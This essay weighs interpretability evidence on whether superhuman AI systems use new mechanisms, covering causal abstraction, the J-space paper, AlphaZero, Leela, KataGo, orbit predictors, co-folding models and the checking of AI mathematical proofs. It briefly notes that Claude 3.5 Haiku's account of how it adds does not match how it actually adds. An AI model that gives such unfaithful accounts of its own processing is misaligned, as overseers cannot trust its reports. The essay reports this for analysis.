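Causal abstraction maps an algorithm's variables to a network's activity, and its definition does not limit how complicated the map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any network can be matched to any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, that each layer has some pattern of activity that would produce each possible output, and that the network and the algorithm give the same answers on the task.

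The addition network shows roughly why these assumptions are enough. If every sum leaves its own pattern of activity, a complicated map can identify 36 + 59 from its pattern, compute that this sum has a carry, and label the pattern "carry". When the researcher changes the label, the map has to replace the pattern with one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such a pattern exists because activity in the layer can produce any output. The network therefore passes the test whether or not it ever uses a carry, because the map computes the carry itself.

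Sutter and colleagues also fitted powerful maps to language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". These models cannot do the task, but under these maps they still agreed with the algorithm on every swap.

Most researchers already avoid the extreme case by using linear maps, in which a variable corresponds to one or a few directions in the network's activity. A linear map can do very little computing of its own. But the restriction depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and if that assumption is wrong for some network, a linear map will miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the restriction there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

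*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for linear maps, reporting that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causally important variable in a nonlinear form. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols in a clearly nonlinear "onion" arrangement. Researchers who study large models mostly look for linear codes, which may partly explain why no exceptions are known. Neuroscientists often use linear maps to compare brains with computational models, but they disagree about whether those maps allow too much or too little.

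The choice of variables matters as well. Othello-GPT's code for the board looked nonlinear until researchers read it in terms of "mine" and "yours".

Another safeguard is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. If a map fitted to sums below 100 correctly predicts the effects of swaps in larger sums, it probably hasn't just memorized which pattern goes with which sum. But the map could also succeed on new sums if it had itself learned to add. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights would help detect this. If the map does as well there as on the trained network, its success isn't evidence of what the network learned in training.

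### What a claim of novelty needs

These results make conclusion (4) harder to support, but they show what evidence it needs. It first needs a description of the mechanism that could turn out to be false. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the model itself, refers to things that exist in it, traces cause and effect step by step, and can be falsified. "A new kind of reasoning" does not meet this definition. The two-path account of addition comes much closer because it predicts what should happen when someone changes either path.

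*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have no accepted measures of whether an explanation is complete or faithful to the network, and that research so far covers only toy models and small fragments of larger ones. Anyone who claims a new mechanism should therefore state which swaps they tried, how many gave the predicted result and how they chose the map.

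The causal evidence also has to come from the benchmark's own tasks, run under the conditions that produced the score. A model may add 36 and 59 by one method in a single pass, by another when it writes out its working, and by a third when it can run code. If the score came from long written reasoning, an experiment on one-word answers may identify a mechanism that contributed nothing to it.

#### How much of the score the mechanism explains

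A real mechanism can still account for very little of a score. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, offer a way to estimate the share. They remove some of a model's weights and calculate

(original score − score after removal) / (original score − chance score).

Suppose a model scores 85% on a test with four options, where chance is 25%, and people score 73%. If removing one mechanism lowers the model's score to 61%, the model loses 24 of the 60 points it scored above chance, or 40%, and no longer beats people. If removing another lowers the score only to 79%, the model loses 10% of those points. The second mechanism may be new and interesting, but the model still beats people without it.

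Kim and colleagues studied abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts, rather than mechanisms. For each ability, they wrote 2,000 questions with the help of another language model, then removed the weights that mattered most for those questions, about 1% of the weights in one type of layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depended most on the weights linked to factual recall and to understanding relationships between things, and only moderately on those linked to quantitative reasoning. Either GSM8K is less of a mathematics test than it seems, or the question sets do not isolate the abilities they are named for.

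Some shares were negative because removing certain weights raised the score. A large share can also be uninformative. Removing whatever lets a model read the question would bring most scores down to chance, giving a share of 100%, but every language model has to read the question. The opposite test is therefore useful too. It keeps the proposed mechanism, replaces the rest with something simpler, and measures how much of the score remains.

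#### Whether earlier models have it too

Researchers also have to look for the mechanism in earlier models that scored lower. If they find it there, working equally well, it is not new to AI and does not explain the improvement. If they find a weaker version, the newer model may have refined an existing mechanism. Failing to find it is harder to interpret, because the method may work less well on the older model. The failure is stronger evidence that the mechanism is absent if the same method finds other known mechanisms in that model.

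This comparison is difficult because outsiders can rarely see the weights of the most capable models, old or new. The companies that own those models can make it, and so can anyone with open models of different ages.

### The global workspace paper

Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, and that information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports a similar arrangement inside several Claude models. The paper does not claim that this arrangement produced a record score or that earlier models lacked it, so not meeting the requirements above is not a flaw in the paper. But because it contains some of the most detailed causal evidence about commercial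 models, it is a good test of how far such evidence can support a claim of novelty.

#### How they found it

The researchers looked for internal activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. If *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activity at layer *l* and position *t* in the text, they calculated

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

over 1,000 prompts and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. This measures how a small change in one layer typically affects the last layer. Combined with the step that turns the last layer into word scores, it gives a direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call activity made up of a small number of these directions the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

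When the model is given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. This alone would be no stronger evidence than a probe result. The researchers then replaced the "spider" component of the model's activity with an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new component 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

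In successful trials, swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that the model uses the hidden step to find the answer. If the hidden-step swap had worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, 8, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

#### Present but not used

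The paper also gives an example of why probes are weak evidence. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When they swapped this internal representation of "Spanish" for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens could read the language in both cases, but the model relied on that representation only to answer the question about authors.

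In another experiment, the researchers built a probe for each hidden step without using the lens, then split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically made up only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading into the J-space. Most of what the probes picked up therefore had little effect of its own on these answers.

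In one of the outside reviews Anthropic published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache connect the J-space with the mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds and how it says it adds. They note that people also invent accounts of how they did something. They suggest that a model may be able to report what is in its J-space but not the routine processing outside it, though they add that this is not yet well documented.

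#### How the paper compares with the requirements

The paper describes the J-space precisely enough for others to test it, but leaves out much of the mechanism. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out in his review that the lens finds the variables a model stores but shows little about how the model computes them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. This is good evidence about the order of the steps, but the model could carry out each addition with two parallel paths or in some other way. Gurnee and colleagues also say they do not know what causes information to enter the J-space.

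The word "workspace" may suggest more than the experiments establish. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for both report and reasoning. They think more evidence is needed to show that these representations form a single system, and still more to show that this system has the structure that global workspace theory describes. Separate mechanisms that each influence future words could produce some of the same results.

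The causal evidence comes mainly from short questions the researchers wrote for the purpose, not from tests on which a model set a record. To see how much ordinary tasks depend on the J-space, they gave Sonnet 4.5 fourteen kinds of task while removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarization and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU hardly changed, even when the researchers removed the directions from the widest range of layers.

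The J-space therefore explains very little of Sonnet's MMLU score, at least by this measure. On GSM8K, removing it did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately. The researchers suggest that a model that writes the steps down doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. Most systems with record scores reason at length in writing, so their scores might depend on the J-space less than the results on short questions suggest. Nobody has measured this.

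The comparison with earlier models is the weakest part of the case for novelty. Gurnee and colleagues studied several recent Claude models and do not know how the J-space changes with a model's size or when it appears in training, though they report that it exists before the training that turns a model into an assistant. They also cite earlier work in which other researchers used an older version of the lens to read the hidden step of a two-step question from a model's middle layers, and changed the answer by altering that step.

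Nanda and two junior researchers tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. Several results replicated, including those that required working across languages, but the results on arithmetic and on planning rhymes in poetry did not. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so the test could not show that Qwen used the step. Nanda thinks those questions may have been too easy, and that mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the arithmetic and poetry failures. These failures do not show that Qwen lacks the J-space, though finding it only in the stronger models would be some evidence that it was new.

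## Systems that exceed people and what was found inside them

Researchers have examined the internals of several systems that play better than people or predict better than earlier software. These systems test premise (3) and conclusion (4) more directly than small research networks do. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, list three things that might put a system ahead of people: more computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge people don't have. Deep Blue's advantage was mostly computing power. New reasoning would appear in a system's learned algorithm and new knowledge in its representations, so either would support (4), but more computing power alone would not.

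### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A tree search uses these numbers to explore promising lines, and training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues note in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that AlphaZero reliably beat both top players and the previous generation of chess programs. Their 2021 preprint attributes this level of play to the network and the search together, so AlphaZero's results are not evidence about the network alone.

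The network has a residual design, familiar from image recognition, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. McGrath and colleagues tested whether the network had developed human chess concepts. They took formulas for concepts such as king safety and material (the total value of the pieces) from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and programmed another 116 concepts themselves. Then they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions for each concept, at every block and at many points in the network's training.

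The probes at least partly recovered many of the concepts, and did much better on the trained network than on the raw board or an untrained network. In many cases accuracy stayed low for about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly, with most of the increase occurring in the first ten of the network's 20 blocks. When the researchers predicted the network's evaluation from the difference in piece counts, the fitted weights came close to the piece values that beginners learn.

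This older result is only correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, but it counts against the idea that a system far above people must think in terms unfamiliar to them. However, Stockfish's measures of threats and material became harder to read from parts of the network late in training, when AlphaZero was strongest. The researchers also broke the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. These patterns might represent new ideas or familiar ones missing from the list of concepts.

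McGrath and colleagues also compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of the trained networks gave a knight move probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave a pawn move 89% and 86%. Many players consider the moves equally good. A researcher who had studied only one run could easily have mistaken the high probability it gave one move for a consequence of the architecture.

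### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched the same kind of network for ideas that people lack. They started from the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and the worse lines it rejected. For a preferred line, they looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity for a position in the preferred line and *z*⁻ is the activity for the corresponding position in a rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. The researchers call the result a concept.

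The researchers then tested whether each of these concepts could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in a concept's example positions, and trained it on some of the examples. They kept the concept only if this training helped with new examples more than training on random AlphaZero positions did. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Another filter tested novelty by keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed a further 27.1%. There was already a hint that AlphaZero's games contained something human games lacked. In one late layer, 17,184 positions from its games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from grandmaster games. The raw positions showed no such difference.

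#### The grandmasters' results

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the lines and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

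In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, it lets White come out better after giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever".

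The improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret. The student network's training was compared with practice on random positions, but the grandmasters had no control. They may have learned to expect strange moves, though the paper describes this as less likely for such experienced players. Solutions also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but its standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice an error of 0.3, but the evidence is weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would make it.

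#### In what sense the concepts are new

Of the findings in this section, AlphaZero's concepts are the most likely to be new to people. Players already knew most of the ideas behind them, such as provoking a weak pawn or giving up material for a lasting advantage, but Schut and colleagues think the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines these ideas and when it applies them. Their novelty filter cannot fully settle this, because it compares AlphaZero with a sample of human games and not with everything grandmasters know.

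AlphaZero did not need a new architecture to learn these concepts. The study does not show how the network works out that a concept applies, or how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on the concepts. The 2023 preprint of the study includes a causal test, in which AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a theme when the researchers strengthened that concept's direction in the network's activity. But the themes came from a standard set of human chess puzzles, so the test is stronger evidence for the method than for the new concepts.

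### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, and the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the engine's search and studied a single pass through the network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. Without search, the network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is very strong, but only the full engine with search clearly exceeds the best people.

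Leela could play this well by applying rules of thumb to the current position, or by working out what will happen next. To test which, the researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice of move. They then ran the network on the changed board and copied its activity, one square at a time, into a run on the original board.

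The square where Leela's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 typically lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head often carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. Zeroing this one connection, out of about 1.5 million attention values, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The probe alone would be weak evidence, but the probe and the interventions together are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles.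 The puzzles were chosen because they seemed to require looking ahead, so they don't show how often Leela does it in ordinary positions.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was only faintly readable. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as would be expected if the network considers both.

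The effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle. The fifth move's square mattered a lot in some patterns of captures and barely at all in others. A general search routine would probably give more consistent results, so Leela may have learned several partial procedures that each work in certain kinds of position.

Looking ahead is one of the oldest methods in computer chess, and Deep Blue used a hand-written version of it. Leela's network learned from games in which an earlier version used tree search to choose moves. The new finding was that a transformer could learn to do some look-ahead within a single pass.

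#### When the network finds the move and does not play it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's look-ahead does not always decide its move. They applied the network's output stage to the activity after each layer to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move appeared in a middle layer and then disappeared. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and, using similar selection rules, 23,601 that the network solved.

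With fifteen layers, the network could hit on the right move in one of them by luck. But it still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before the last processing step, and the tests from Jenner and colleagues gave similar but somewhat weaker signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. The network's estimate of who would win also favoured the position after the right move in 97% of the forgotten puzzles.

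In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed its internal activity away from a preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. This is plausible, but pushing a network towards aggression should make it find more sacrifices even if that conclusion is wrong. The figure is most convincing if the network still plays most sound quiet moves after the same push.

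The forgotten puzzles add a practical difficulty for conclusion (4). Researchers could correctly identify a sophisticated algorithm inside a system and show that it is active, while another part of the network determines many of the scored answers.

### KataGo's blind spot

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any person. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it. The most successful strategy captures a large KataGo group that forms a closed ring.

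This "cyclic" attack worked even when KataGo's search visited positions ten million times before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's superhuman score still accurately measured how it does against ordinary opponents, who rarely play for such rings, but it did not mean that no person could beat it.

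#### What a systematic error reveals

KataGo's mistakes reveal more about its algorithm than scattered mistakes would, because they depend on a particular shape. The rule for capturing a ring is the same as for any other group, so rings would not be a special problem if the network had learned a fully general way of judging whether a group is in danger. The blind spot is therefore good evidence that it had not, and could not have been inferred from its score.

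Extensive search did not help KataGo, probably because the fault is in its learned evaluation. The search relies on the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, so if the network evaluates a ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the lines in which it dies. Other Go programs lose to the same strategy, so the fault is also unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Such a fault could arise if the network estimated a group's empty points by passing a total from stone to stone and adding the empty points next to each one. This can work well in a line of stones, but in a ring the total can return to where it started, so the same points are counted again. A ring with only two empty points left could then seem to have many. This is a hypothesis about KataGo, which researchers could test by comparing the network's activity for rings and open groups. Wang and colleagues began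 making comparisons of that kind.

#### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense. A retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The developers added positions from newer attacks in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move. The rings in this attack were larger and more oblong than those in the original.

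These changes in shape make little difference to correct play, and people can handle them easily. They should not have mattered to KataGo either if the additional training had taught it the general rule. It seems to have learned about the kinds of ring in its training data and only partly about rings in general. The training did help, since the attackers won less often than against the undefended version, and later versions may be better.

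KataGo evidently judges rings by a different mechanism from a good human player's, so (4) is true of it in one sense. But KataGo is a familiar kind of network, and its blind spot isn't evidence of a mechanism that earlier AI systems lacked. AlphaZero may have weaknesses too. Schut and colleagues mention, in a 2023 preprint, a study suggesting that carefully chosen disturbances could mislead it.

### Predicting orbits without a force law

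A system can also predict nature accurately without learning the law that explains it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For circular orbits, Kepler's rule is that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun:

*T*² ∝ *r*³.

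A planet four times as far away therefore takes eight times as long to go round. Newton's law gives the same answer by calculating the effect of the Sun's pull, which causes one-sixteenth of the acceleration at that distance. Predictions of where planets on such orbits will be cannot show which method was used, because both methods give the same answers. They differ on other tasks, such as working out how a moon moves when two planets pull on it. Newton's law applies directly to this case, but Kepler's rule does not account for the second pull.

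Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this difference to examine a transformer trained on orbits. With their method, the inductive bias probe, they give a trained model a little information about a new task and examine how it extrapolates. If what the model had learned was organized around Newtonian mechanics, a few examples of the forces on planets should have helped it predict the right forces elsewhere.

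The model predicted orbits very accurately but had not learned the force law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that gravitational forces did not emerge in the network's representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear. This is consistent with the world-model theorems, because they assume an agent that succeeds at many different goals and this model had only one prediction task.

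The orbit study shows that a model can predict with near-perfect accuracy and still lack the mechanism that people would most like to infer from that accuracy. The task has no human baseline, so the study is not an example of a beyond-human score, but a model that beat every astronomer at predicting orbits could lack that mechanism too.

The probe shows which ideas a model uses when it learns something new, not everything the network contains. In Othello, for example, Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal, whereas Othello-GPT had an internal board that researchers could read and edit. These findings are compatible, because a network can represent the board for one purpose but rely on something simpler when it adapts to another. The orbit result is still useful evidence about how far the model's knowledge will transfer, since models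 that did better on the probe also did better when trained further on related tasks.

### Physics in structure predictors

Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that work by binding to a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, is a "co-folding" model, which predicts the shape of a protein together with its ligand. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 0.2 nanometres of its true position in 80.5% of cases on a standard benchmark, and in 93.2% when the input specified the pocket. The relevant comparison is with earlier software, because people do not usually attempt such predictions unaided.

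A model might accurately predict how a ligand binds to a protein by learning which arrangements of atoms are physically stable, or by recognizing proteins and ligands similar to those in its training data. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested several models by making changes that should have altered how the ligand binds. When they changed the binding site so that it should no longer have held the ligand, the models could still put the ligand in its original place, whereas a model that tracked the physical forces should have moved it.

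Recognition of similar cases explains this well, because a protein with an altered pocket still resembles its relatives in the training data, which hold the ligand in the usual place. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports this explanation, finding that the accuracy of current models on its benchmark depended strongly on how similar the test cases were to the training data. In some failures the model never produced the right position, and in others it did but ranked a wrong one higher.

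The altered binding sites are a slightly unfair test, because a co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere even when the ligand would not bind. In that case, the old pocket may be as reasonable a position as any other. A model that had learned the relevant physics should still become less confident, so its confidence is worth checking along with the ligand's position.

#### The case for an energy function

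Evidence also suggests that an earlier model, AlphaFold 2, learned some physics. A protein tends to fold into a shape with low energy, so a function that estimates a shape's energy can be used to compare candidate structures. AlphaFold 2 normally relies heavily on data about related proteins, whose evolution contains clues about which parts touch. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov withheld these data and gave it candidate structures instead. It still ranked the candidates by quality very accurately. They concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function, and that it normally used the evolutionary data to find roughly where to look among the possible shapes for one with low energy.

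*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes a result that fits this view. Searches using AlphaFold 2 structures found about as many new ligands, of similar quality, as searches using structures measured in the laboratory. The paper suggests that the predicted structures may be alternative low-energy shapes of the protein. This is much weaker evidence, because a model could produce usable shapes without estimating energy.

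The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tasks. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested how AlphaFold 2 judges the shape of a protein alone, while Masters and colleagues tested how later models place ligands. Training data for ligands are much scarcer relative to the range of possible molecules, so a model might learn approximately how proteins fold and still rely on similar examples for ligands. A scoring function can also rank realistic candidates correctly but fail when someone changes the chemistry in a way that never occurs in nature. The claim that a model has "learned the physics" is therefore too broad to test as a whole.

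### How the cases compare

In the table, "familiar" means earlier AI systems or human experts already used the design or idea. The robustness entries cover only the kinds of change described above.

| System | Performance | Architecture | Concepts or method found | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Above the best players | Familiar | Mostly familiar, some possibly new to people | Possibly vulnerable to chosen disturbances |
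| Leela's network without search | Very strong, below the full engine | Familiar | Familiar: look-ahead | Brittle when the solution is a sacrifice |
| KataGo | Above the best players | Familiar | No general rule for rings; actual method unknown | Brittle against ring strategies |
| Orbit transformer | Highly accurate, no human baseline | Familiar | No Newtonian force law | Poor transfer to tasks about forces |
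| AlphaFold 3 and similar models | Above earlier software | Partly new | Disputed: some physics, much reliance on similar cases | Brittle when the binding site changes |

AlphaFold 3 has the least conventional architecture of the five. We know this from its developers' description, not from its score. The strongest evidence of new knowledge comes from AlphaZero, which used a familiar kind of network and search. A new architecture and new knowledge can occur separately, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

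## Assessing answers that people cannot readily check

To establish premise (1), that the system scores above people, someone has to know which answers are right. On most benchmarks, experts supply those answers, which limits what the benchmark can measure. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines grandmasters in 1970 grading the moves of chess programs. Their grades would have ranked the programs well for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones. Ten years later, the programs were all better than the best people, and the grades would have been meaningless.

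Suppose 50 of 1,000 medical scans each contain a cancer, but radiologists can see only 40 of the cancers. If the radiologists write the answer key, a system that finds those 40 gets full marks, while a system that finds all 50 appears to have raised ten false alarms. More careful experts can correct an ordinary mistake in an answer key, but they can't see these ten cancers either. The cancers may become visible a year later, though Manheim doubts anyone would go back and check.

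### Contests, and questions made from their answers

Chess programs are now rated by their results against one another. The rules decide who won, even if nobody understands the moves. In the usual rating system, a player rated *R*₁ can expect this share of the points against a player rated *R*₂:

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A player with a lead of 400 Elo points is expected to score about 91% against the lower-rated player. If one program has that lead over the best person, and a second program has the same lead over the first, the second should score about 99% against the person, even if they never play each other. According to Manheim, we know from games between programs that chess programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to become far better than the best people. A grandmaster might not have been able to tell this just by playing them.

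A rating measures results over whole games, so it doesn't show which moves were good. It also assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weaker ones. That assumption failed when an amateur who had learned the ring strategy beat superhuman Go programs. The method also needs a contest with rules, and two systems that recommend treatments for the same patient can't play each other. Chatbot Arena, a website that rates language models, has people vote for the better of two answers instead, but then the result depends on human judgment again.

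Testers can also start with an answer and make a question from it. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which are much harder to find than to check. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does this with sequences. A rule such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" produces a list, and the test shows the first few items and asks for the next ones. The difficulty of a question is

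ℓ(*p*) + log₂ τ(*p*),

where ℓ(*p*) is the length in bits of a description *p* of the rule, given the items shown, and τ(*p*) is the number of steps a reference model takes to apply it. The difficulty is the smallest such total, which in practice the test can only estimate. Each additional bit roughly doubles the search a solver may need. Twelve language models did worse on questions that this measure rated as harder, with a correlation of −0.79, and no human scores went into the measure.

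The sequence must have only one reasonable continuation. After *a, b, b, c, c*, the next letter is *c* if each letter appears once more than the one before, but *d* if every letter after *a* appears twice. The test uses a language model to search for competing rules like these and excludes the sequences that have them. If the search misses a rule, the answer key may be wrong, and a very capable system might lose marks for finding that rule. The method also can't produce an open research question, because the tester must already know the answer.

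### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can verify an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. This requires no understanding of the subject, so the kernel can check a proof that no person has read.

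Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2", the statement is false, since 2 is not the sum of two primes, and a model can disprove it in one line. The disproof would pass Lean's checks even though Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

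Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof. On Lean's public leaderboard, new problems go through a careful review, but software alone checks the solutions. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with formal proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. Readers also need to check any new definitions those statements use. The release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

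#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that the manuscripts do not represent 722 solved problems, because they form 372 groups, and a group can include several consequences of one result or alternative proofs of it.

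About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Experts have to check the rest. In February, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish that a proof was correct without expert review, even for ten research problems whose authors already had solutions.

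OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Experts could have read only a small part of the collection by then, so the share withdrawn or revised (17 manuscripts, or 2.4%) is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

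The release is also hard to use as evidence for premise (1). If the problems were all unsolved, people's score on them is zero, but only because of how OpenAI chose the problems. The human panel's 100% on ARC-AGI-2 also resulted from how the problems were selected. Some of OpenAI's questions may have had little attention. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of them itself, because they were so specific, and OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. A system that chooses its own questions can favour ones it can answer. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would make the successes easier to interpret.

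Even the claim that a problem is unsolved needs checking. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts how Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, replied that "open" meant only that he had not seen a solution. GPT-5 had only found existing solutions in published papers. A Lean version of those proofs would have passed every check without showing that people had solved the problems first.

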